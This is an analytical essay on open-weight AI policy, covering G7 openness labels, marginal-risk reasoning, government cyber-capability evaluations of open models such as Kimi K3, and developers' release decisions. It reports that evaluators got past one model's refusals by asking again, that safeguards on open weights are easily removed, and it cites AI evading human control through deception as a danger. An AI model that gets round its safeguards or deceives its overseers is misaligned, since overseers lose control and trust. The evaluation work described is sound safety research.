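Read literally, the passage attributes these risks to closed models and partial releases. This makes some sense for oversight, because outsiders can investigate a model more thoroughly with its training data and code, and may find flaws that the developer missed. But it makes little sense for malicious use. A top-tier release includes everything in the Open Weights tier plus the training code and data, so an attacker can do at least as much with it, and neither addition makes the safeguards harder to remove.

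The ministers may have had partial releases in mind. Most leading open models come with weights but no training data, so a user cannot easily check whether the developer trained in a hidden weakness. That concern would fit the introduction's mention of supply-chain risks, and several G7 governments are wary of Chinese models for this reason. The wording might also be a compromise between officials who wanted to mention the risks of open models and a partner organisation that promotes open source. It could also be a drafting mistake, like the one in the glossary. The Vision does not show which explanation is right.

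The ministers left the subject of risk for later, and the paper they relied on for the benefits also left it out. OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper written for the G7, examines the effects of openness on growth, innovation and national AI industries. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper found that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower cost, and that countries with more open-source AI activity tend to have higher growth. The article also notes that the OECD put risks outside the paper's scope. Ministers could therefore use the paper to see what they might gain from openness, but not to judge whether the gain was worth the risk for any particular model.

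### An American definition based on capability

A definition can take danger into account. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined a "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples:

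- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities. This is the right approach for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The phrase about easy modification serves the same purpose. Whether a model qualified did not depend on its licence or on which components were released.

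The order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the government adopted better criteria. The second threshold was lower because a small, specialised model could be dangerous. Size and computation are easy to measure, but thresholds based on them tend to become outdated as developers learn to make smaller models more capable. The descriptions of dangerous tasks should last longer, though someone has to test whether a model can perform those tasks.

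The order stated that publishing a model's weights could bring substantial benefits and security risks. It did not ban the release of any model's weights, but directed the Commerce Department to study the question. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights at the time or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed indicators of risk, and act if the risk grew too large.

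*Beyond the Binary* records that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That removed the definition and the reporting requirement, but the NTIA's reasoning does not depend on either. Together, the order and the NTIA's report provided a description of the models that matter and a procedure for deciding what to do about them, both of which the G7's Vision lacks. They did not reach a stricter conclusion, since the NTIA applied a definition based on danger and still advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being.

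### Can a label show that a release is safe?

The case against relying on labels such as the G7's can be set out in four steps:

1. A label depends on which components a developer releases and what the licence allows.
2. The danger of a release depends mainly on what people can do with the model, including after they have modified it.
3. Two models can come with the same components and licence and have very different abilities.
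4. Therefore, a label cannot show whether a release is safe.

The first step is true of the G7's tiers, the OSI's definition and the Linux Foundation's classes. To illustrate the third, suppose a developer released a small translation model and a model that breaks into corporate networks, both under Apache 2.0 with deployment code. Both would be Open Weights AI. Kimi K3 is in the tier below because of its licence, but the licence makes no difference to a criminal who runs the model privately.

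The second step needs qualifying, because components do affect danger. All four G7 tiers include downloadable weights, so the developer of a model with any of these labels cannot recall it or enforce its safeguards. Publishing the training data may also help with safety, because outsiders can then check whether hazardous material was filtered out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, considers such filtering one of the most durable protections available. It is hard to train a model on the missing material later, though users can still supply it in a prompt. A label therefore gives some evidence about control and verification, but almost none about the model's abilities. The conclusion holds for labels of this kind, but the American order shows that a government can write a definition that depends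 on ability.

Defenders can reply that the labels were never meant to authorise a release. The Vision "aims to provide greater clarity in the use of terminology", according to the declaration the G7 (2026) ministers issued with it. It is also "without prejudice" to other rules, including those on AI governance and cybersecurity. On this view, a label describes what a release contains, and other rules govern who may have access to it.

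There are practical reasons to keep the question of whether a model is open separate from whether it is safe. If a model had to be safe to count as open source, its label might change whenever someone discovered a new attack or defenders improved their systems. Developers would also have a reason to play down a model's abilities to keep the label. Researchers should be able to find out whether the training data is available without waiting for a decision on cyber risk.

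But the reply works only if other rules decide which releases are acceptable. The EU has some such rules, which give developers of models with systemic risk extra duties before and after release. Most G7 countries have none specific to open weights. The ministers also did more than define terms, since they wrote in the same declaration that they expect the Vision to extend the benefits of openness. A document that encourages openness in general needs to address the cases where openness would be harmful, even if its definitions do not.

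### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The OECD's primer instead addresses dual use by advising decision-makers to weigh the marginal risk of a release against its marginal benefit. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The primer also advises decision-makers to consider whether they could get the same benefit without releasing the weights, or reduce the risk without withholding them.

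Assessing marginal risk avoids the common mistake of treating any harmful use as a reason to withhold a model. Withholding a model because it can explain how to write a phishing email would achieve little, since anyone can already find such explanations. The same reasoning can also count against a release. If a model would let people with no training carry out attacks that now take an expert, the marginal risk is high even if most users are honest.

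The result depends heavily on the baseline. In a later article on the primer, the OECD suggests that the marginal risk may be small if closed commercial systems already offer the same abilities. That is true only if people who would misuse an open model can get the same help from a closed one. A company may monitor its service and refuse requests to attack a network, but users can remove the safeguards from an open model of equal ability. The open model should therefore be compared without its safeguards, and the closed model with them. Closed models' safeguards sometimes fail, which reduces the difference, but it can still be large.

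The OECD also warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release makes the next one look more acceptable. Suppose criminals succeed in 5% of attempts at some attack, and a government accepts any model that adds no more than two percentage points to the success rate with the best available model. Ten successive models could each add two points and pass, raising the rate to 25%. If the government measured each release against the original 5%, it would reject the second.

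With a fixed baseline, however, the government would keep refusing models even after the ability had spread widely by other means. The OECD therefore recommends using marginal analysis as part of a broader risk assessment. A government could limit both the harm that each release adds and the total harm over several years. To do this, it would need measurements of what open models can do.

### How far behind are open models?

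The best public evidence comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI published its first analysis of how far leading open models trailed closed ones at attacking computer systems. It used two methods to test GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners and eight suited experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model generally made ten attempts. The table compares each open model with closed models from Anthropic and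 OpenAI.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed models | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row of the table suggests that this figure is too small for DeepSeek's model on longer attacks. Sonnet 4.5 was not even the best closed model for this work when it came out. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations than short tasks.

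Other estimates suggest a narrowing gap, although they measure different things. *Beyond the Binary* cites 2024 research that put open models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general gap of four to eight months, based on data from other organisations.

Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with an open model, which partly compensates for its lower ability.

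AISI's tests probably underestimated the open models slightly, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from them. But the tests may also overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no defenders and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results do not apply to other dangers, such as biological weapons, for which the OECD called the evidence inconclusive in 2025.

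A gap measured in months can also be misleading when progress is uneven. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The open models in its study matched closed models from before that jump. AISI does not claim to know whether open developers will repeat the jump within a few months. If they do, defenders will have had little time to prepare.

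### The assessment of Kimi K3

The next test came within days, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot still offered only as a hosted service. They published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out.

The test used a public set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

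On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and the two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it initial access.

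This evidence supports both sides of the argument over release. K3 was well behind the frontier, so it did not give attackers the best existing tools. But it was ahead of the best open model the institutes had tested, so it gave people without access to a closed model something new. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards. A criminal may therefore be able to do more with K3 than with a public closed model on some tasks, despite K3's lower scores.

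The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, and K3's overall rating is based only on the Chrome flaws. They also tested the model before anyone outside Moonshot could fine-tune it, so the figures do not measure what a determined attacker could get from the weights.

The assessment did not say whether Moonshot should publish the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the company later published them with a technical report. Both governments had useful information before this irreversible decision, but they had no agreed standard for judging it and no authority over a company in Beijing. The G7's labels, published two months earlier, would have been the same for K3 even if it had completed the attack every time.

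An international group of experts published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the report accepts that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the additional risk, but warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. It also describes methods for making safeguards harder to remove as promising but, so far, difficult to make robust. The report came out before the advances of April, so its judgement of the balance between benefits and risks may already need revision.

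### Proposals to tie release to assessed risk

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* contains the most detailed proposal. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to place each model in one of three zones before release:

- **Green.** The risk is broadly acceptable, even after someone modifies the model. The developer may publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of harm.
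- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer should release the model in stages, limit it to approved researchers or users, or offer it as a hosted service while deciding about the weights.
- **Red.** The model crosses a line for a specific danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer should suspend or postpone the release.

To choose a zone, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope with the harm. They should judge its abilities as modified by a skilled attacker rather than as released. An open model should therefore reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A model could later move to a safer zone if hospitals, banks and software companies improve their defences.

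Z.ai says it followed a staged process for GLM-5.3 in August. It first gave access to approved security partners, then offered the model more widely through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a commercial developer can delay publication without giving it up. It is weaker evidence that the process would stop a release, because Z.ai helped write the rules and released the model in the end.

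The zones also leave a lot to judgement. The writers ask for an overall assessment of the four factors rather than a separate test for each, so two honest developers could disagree about the same model. They also recommend only light checks for models well below the closed frontier, which included Kimi K3 in July, although it could complete a simulated network attack. As closed models improve, increasingly capable open models would qualify for light checks, which is the boiling-frog problem again. The fixed red lines should catch the worst cases, and the writers advise developers to review the combined effect of successive releases.

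*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, puts the burden of proof on the developer. It proposes that developers open a model only when there is "credible evidence" that the risks can be effectively mitigated. Independent experts and government institutes would set the thresholds, and governments would enforce them and prepare the public for misuse. The researchers want common standards because one company can now publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

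This rule is stricter than a comparison of marginal risks and benefits. Current safeguards are so easy to remove that few highly capable models could satisfy the rule, and a developer might have to withhold a model even if its benefits were much greater than its risks. The rule would be easier to accept if it applied only to models above a tested level of danger, which is roughly the intended scope, since it is limited to advanced AI.

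*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the American government set performance and safety targets for open models and promise to pay developers whose models meet them, rather than require permission for release. Hedlin thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars. Developers who publish weights have trouble raising money, so the payments could give them a reason to do safety work that their users do not pay for. The government would have to define a safe open model precisely enough to decide which models qualify. The scheme would cover only American developers, and a company could still publish a model that failed the safety targets if it gave up the payment.

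## How the wording is used to justify releasing or withholding a model

Developers, not governments, usually decide whether to publish a model's weights. Because the principles that governments have endorsed are loosely worded, anyone can cite them to defend either publishing the weights or withholding them.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It publishes the weights under a licence that excludes its largest competitors, and tells a parliamentary committee that the release puts international principles into practice. Its reasoning has four steps:

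1. Governments have endorsed openness in AI.
2. This release is open.
3. No limit stated in their principles forbids it.
4. Therefore, governments' principles support the release.

### Where the argument for release fails

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" are promoting more open AI, but most of what they endorsed was not the release of weights. OECD ministers asked governments to invest in open science and open-source tools, UNESCO's members defined open science mainly in terms of papers, data and code, and the New Delhi endorsers wrote about open-source applications. A company that cites these texts to defend publishing weights is using "open" in a different sense from the texts.

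*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Nvidia and others sent to Washington in July 2026, also applies lessons from software to models. It begins with the programmers who shared their code in the 1980s and argues that, because open-source software showed transparency can be more secure than secrecy, AI safety may depend on letting more people test models. This is partly right, since more testers do find more faults. But a programmer who finds a flaw in shared code can usually find the cause by reading the code and then fix it, while nobody can read a model's weights that way. The Brussels think tank CFG adds that users can easily remove safety guardrails from open-weight models, which makes the comparison with ordinary open-source software misleading.

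The company could fix step 1 by citing the Global Digital Compact, in which UN member states explicitly mention open AI models. It would then have to accept the Compact's condition that such models "do no harm", which is awkward for a model that finds software flaws.

Whether step 2 is true depends on the definition. The company's release is open-weight under the OECD's definition, falls into the G7's lowest tier because of its licence, and does not count as open source under the EU's AI Act. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, calls this mixture "Open(ish) AI" and notes that people call Meta's Llama and Mistral's models open although their licences are restrictive.

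The downloadable model may also differ from the one people have heard about. Alibaba presented Qwen3.8-Max as handling both images and text, but according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the downloadable version handles only text. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) describes Meta's Muse Glimmer as nearly identical to its closed model, Muse Spark. But Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, explains that Glimmer is a group of smaller models that Meta built to run on a laptop and trained by having them learn from Spark. An official who read only the Oman Observer article might think Meta had released its best model for download.

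Step 3 treats silence as permission. Documents without legal force contain few prohibitions, so the lack of a ban on a particular release means little. By the same reasoning, the New Delhi declaration would support secrecy, because it doesn't forbid companies to keep their models secret either. A reader may also miss limits elsewhere in the same text, such as the OECD's principle on foreseeable misuse. Webster found the same mistake in some readings of Xi Jinping's July speech.

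Even if the first three steps were sound, step 4 would be too strong. The same governments have also endorsed safety, privacy and security, so a general preference for openness is one reason to release a model, but those concerns can outweigh it. The company could fairly say that either releasing or withholding the model is compatible with the principles.

A more specific text can support a stronger argument. For example, a publicly funded university with a disease-detection model could cite UNESCO's open science recommendation to justify releasing the model, once it had dealt with patients' privacy. It wouldn't need to change the meaning of "open" or rely on what the text leaves out.

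### The mirror argument for withholding

Now suppose the company keeps the same model on its own servers and sells access to it. It could defend this decision as follows:

1. Governments want AI to be safe, and want AI knowledge shared only "as appropriate".
2. People could misuse this model if the company published the weights.
3. Publishing them is therefore not appropriate.
4. Therefore, governments' principles support withholding them.

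The company added the word "only" in step 1. The OECD asks governments to foster the sharing of AI knowledge "as appropriate". Because the phrase qualifies a request to share, it can justify an exception but does not make secrecy the norm.

Step 2 is true of almost any capable model, including many that people can already download. To justify withholding this one, the company needs evidence of marginal risk. Outsiders have trouble checking such evidence without the weights. The company could let a government institute test the model and publish the results.

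Step 3 leaves out the options between full release and none. The company could publish a smaller version, give approved researchers copies, or release the weights later. The danger of the weights also does not explain why a company would withhold its safety test results or a description of its training data. The OECD does not specify who judges what is appropriate, so the company decides for itself while its income is at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. The safety concern may still be valid even if the company has a commercial motive.

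None of the principles requires a private company to publish its model's weights. The company may therefore withhold them, but it can't cite the principles as support for doing so and needs its own reasons. If the model is a product of scientific research, UNESCO's open science recommendation even counts against withholding, because it requires restrictions to be proportionate and justified.

The arguments for releasing and for withholding a model therefore have much the same faults, though only a mistaken release is irreversible. But once a model is released, anybody can check what the company said about its risks.

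### OpenAI, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI has changed its position several times, for reasons based on its own view of the technology and the market. When it announced its founding as a non-profit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. This promise of open science did not mention model weights. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

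In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and released a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

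Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and in August two researchers from Brown University published a replica of the model, which showed that withholding the weights could delay others by only a few months. But OpenAI's reasoning was better than the mirror argument above, because OpenAI named the misuse it feared, released the model in steps, watched what happened and then changed its decision. The OECD adopted its AI recommendation in May, during the staged release, and OpenAI did not rely on it.

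OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI emphasised that customers could run the models on their own machines and adapt them. It also said that open models lower barriers for emerging markets and small organisations, and that American open models would help spread "democratic AI rails". The point about emerging markets resembles the language of the summit declarations, though OpenAI did not cite them.

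Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that this version did not reach the "High" capability level in its safety framework. OpenAI set that threshold itself, but such a test is far better evidence for a release than the lack of a rule against it.

### Meta, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter arguing that open source AI was the way forward. He wrote that developers wanted to adapt models, control costs, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. He also argued that open models would spread power more widely and be safer, because more people could examine them. Meta's own reasons were that it did not want to build its products on a rival's platform, and that giving models away cost it little revenue, since it did not make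 its money by selling access to them. The accompanying Llama 3.1 licence was too restrictive to count as open source by the OSI's standard.

A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a reason to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In 2026, Meta declined to publish the weights of Muse Spark because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by the blogger consensusdrift, quotes an assessment that a Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The assessment refers to a "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards.

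On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg defended the decision in an essay of about 6,500 words, mostly about power. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted "balance of power" 23 times and "open source" 16 times. Quoted in The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026), Zuckerberg calls it "inherently problematic" to think that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He also wants American open models to be the best in the world. Nolan notes his argument that policy should reduce the disadvantages American developers face against Chinese rivals, including in training data. Nolan suggests that Meta may also be trying to regain momentum after some disappointing models.

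Meta's safety argument in 2026 had the right form because it concerned a specific model and a stated threshold. A promise to publish a later version is consistent with that argument if new safeguards still work after people modify the weights, or if tests show the danger was smaller than Meta thought. Otherwise, competition is the more likely reason for withholding the model. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. If the board publishes its reviews, outsiders will be able to tell whether the reason was safety or competition.

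### Alibaba's choices

Alibaba has given commercial reasons, unrelated to misuse, for withholding models. In spring 2026, it launched three closed models in one week, including Qwen3.5-Omni, whose predecessor had been open. According to the South Korean news site Digital Today, the company cited download figures showing that the Omni series was less popular with developers. Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, said the top priority was always to build a flagship model with the best performance, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly urgent.

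Alibaba also kept its flagship models closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the company had not published the weights of its top-tier models since late 2025. In August 2026, it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, weeks after its competitor Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as a response to Moonshot, which would mean that competition prompted it rather than any international declaration.

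Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has used language closer to that of governments. According to Lawfare, it marketed GLM-5.2 by promising "borderless access" the day after American export controls cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. The phrase echoes the UN's emphasis on access for all countries, though Z.ai was addressing businesses.

### Nvidia and Anthropic on bans

In July 2026, American officials were discussing measures against Chinese open models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could sanction the companies that make them. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang then led an open letter. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Amazon, which had not signed at first.

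The signatories argue that start-ups and universities can use open weights without training a model from scratch, that customers can avoid being locked in to one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be breached. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions.

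Many signatories would profit if the government took this advice. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run models, regardless of who made the models. OpenAI's position is harder to explain. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were united against open models, but OpenAI signed the letter within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google, which also signed, still depend on selling access to closed models, as does Anthropic, the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

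Dario Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic, denying that he wanted a ban. He agrees with the letter about access, competition and customer control. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to an army. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may make such attacks more likely, but that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

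He proposes mandatory safety tests, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

Amodei disagrees with the signatories about safety. He disputes that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. This is a serious objection, because the signatories' argument draws mainly on software, where a fix can reach many computers quickly. But he somewhat overstates their position, since they write only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

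Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. A safety test that applies equally to open and closed models could be harder for open ones to pass, because a closed developer can monitor use and block accounts. But closed developers do have more control over their models, and Amodei wants less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, to be exempt.

### How often do developers cite governments' principles?

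The table sorts these cases by how closely the developer's stated reasons are connected to international principles. The strongest connection would be a direct citation, followed by shared vocabulary, such as references to wider access for poorer countries. "Other grounds" means the developer gave other reasons, such as competition, cost or a specific danger.

| Case | Main reasons given | Connection |
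|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding, 2015 | Benefit to humanity, scientific publication | Other grounds; before the main principles existed |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Misuse of generated text | Other grounds |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Customer control, American influence, fewer barriers for emerging markets | Some shared vocabulary |
| Meta's letter, 2024 | Cost, independence from suppliers, safety, spread of power | Some shared vocabulary |
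| Meta's return to open weights, 2026 | Balance of power, competition with China | Some shared vocabulary |
| Alibaba's closed models, 2026 | Downloads, priority for the flagship | Other grounds |
| Nvidia and others, 2026 | Competition, cost, control, American leadership | Some shared vocabulary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Military rivalry, biological and cyber risk | Other grounds |

None of these reasons is backed by a direct citation of an international text. The signatories of the July letter wrote it to influence policy but cite no such text. Amodei's statement comes closest by quoting Vice-President Vance's speech at the Paris summit, but the quotation is about authoritarian governments and does not come from the summit's declaration. The trade body CCIA left openness out of its priorities for the UN's Global Dialogue.

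Developers' use of the same words as the principles is weak evidence that the principles influenced them, because programmers talked about openness and access long before governments did. Developers also had more persuasive arguments. American companies were trying to convince officials in Washington, who care about competition with China, and customers, who care about price and control. A non-binding OECD recommendation addressed to governments as funders would do little to persuade either group.

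It therefore seems unlikely that vague wording caused any of these decisions, or that a better definition would have changed them. However, these eight cases come from a few large companies. The principles are mostly addressed to public universities and ministries, which may have more reason to cite them. The wording has clearer effects when something depends on whether a model is labelled open, such as the AI Act's exemption or a grant that requires open release. It also affects how journalists and officials describe what governments have agreed, as it did in coverage of the New Delhi declaration.

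### The charge that "open" serves large companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West criticise this language more broadly in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024. They accept that open releases can be useful, because people can examine, reuse and extend the models. But they argue that releasing a model does little to spread power over AI, since a few companies control most of what it takes to build one: computing power, data, labour and the main software frameworks.

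On their account, openness can even strengthen those companies. Outsiders improve the released model without pay and get used to the developer's tools, and many then rent computers from a large cloud provider to run it. Companies also call their products open when lobbying, so that they can benefit from the good reputation of open-source software and argue that regulation would harm small developers and science.

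The July letter fits this description quite well. It begins with the open-source movement and mentions start-ups, farms and classrooms, while its signatories include chipmakers and cloud companies that would gain customers. Meta's 2024 letter openly described how the company itself would benefit. An argument that serves a company can still be true. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its records private, even if Nvidia sold it those machines.

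People who build on released models tend to judge openness by such practical results. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own computers. They used topic modelling to find relevant discussions among about 52,500 posts and 732,000 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, and analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments in depth.

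Some members were purists, who wanted "open source" to mean that others could rebuild the model, or who insisted on the software licensing rules. Others were pragmatists, who welcomed any release they could use. Members valued open models because these kept working when a supplier changed its service, kept data private, allowed experiments and refused fewer requests. Lee and colleagues conclude that openness, for these members, depended less on a fixed list of components than on what they could do with a model, given their hardware, licences and software.

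This is a good reply to anyone who thinks open weights are of no use to ordinary people, but it does not answer the main criticism, which is that a person who can run and adapt a model without depending on its supplier still cannot train its successor. Lee and colleagues themselves cite Widder and colleagues' argument that even the most open releases leave AI research dependent on data centres and scarce hardware.

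One researcher coded all the forum members' comments, though the team discussed the results. The members were also enthusiasts, so many people would find the software harder to use than they did. Even they complained of steep learning curves, and they found closed models better in some respects, including their command of different languages. Open models' weakness in languages matters a lot to a government that wants them to serve speakers of a small language.

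### Are developers closing their models?

By late 2026, people who depended on released models had reason to worry because Alibaba and Meta had withheld some of their most capable models and several Chinese developers had tightened their licences. Hedlin noted in September that most capable open-weight models were Chinese, which left their users exposed to decisions in Beijing.

On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the AI entries belong to a wider draft covering 40 technologies, and developers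 have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October.

Six days later, an account linked to Chinese state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, and that the new procedure concerns the transfer of the technology itself. It would not affect overseas users of Chinese websites, apps and APIs, even if those services ran on a controlled model.

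China therefore proposes to control the form of access that gives foreigners the most independence, but not the form that keeps them dependent on a Chinese supplier. The New Delhi declaration, which China endorsed, is worded loosely enough to allow this, since a cheap Chinese chatbot could count as an "accessible" approach.

The policy may turn out to be selective. Two months before the draft, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, described an emerging system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. They also explained that Beijing would not want to stop open releases altogether because open weights help make up for a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders think puts China about two years behind the United States.

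Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without impressive models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before the opening of the Shanghai conference where China set up the World AI Cooperation Organization.

The evidence so far points to more conditions on open release rather than an end to it. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not shutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. CNAS, an American security think tank, called the draft a potential shift in China's longtime support for open models. Releases continued, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

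### What this means for countries that rely on open models

Many public projects start from weights that another organization trained. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* cites an index that lists six national projects as using models from the French company Mistral, in whole or in part. They include Denmark's Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. In June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

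If a supplier stops publishing weights, these projects keep the copies they have but don't get the next version. Research cited by Lee and colleagues found that users switch models as soon as a better one appears, so models quickly become obsolete. A national model that cannot be moved to a newer base model may still work in three years, but its users will probably have switched to another.

The projects could switch to another supplier, though the choice is limited. consensusdrift describes Mistral as the nearest thing to a leading open-weight developer outside the United States and China, but the most recent of the six projects built on Mistral's models, PLLuM, dates from February 2025. CFG warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. American open models could be an alternative if Meta keeps its promises and others follow, but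 they would also leave Europe dependent on foreign suppliers.

Using a model through an API carries a different risk. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan compares it to renting property rather than owning it, and notes that three providers handle about 88% of the AI that American businesses use through APIs. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a company that supports open models, so his argument is also a sales argument, but the American order in June lends it support.

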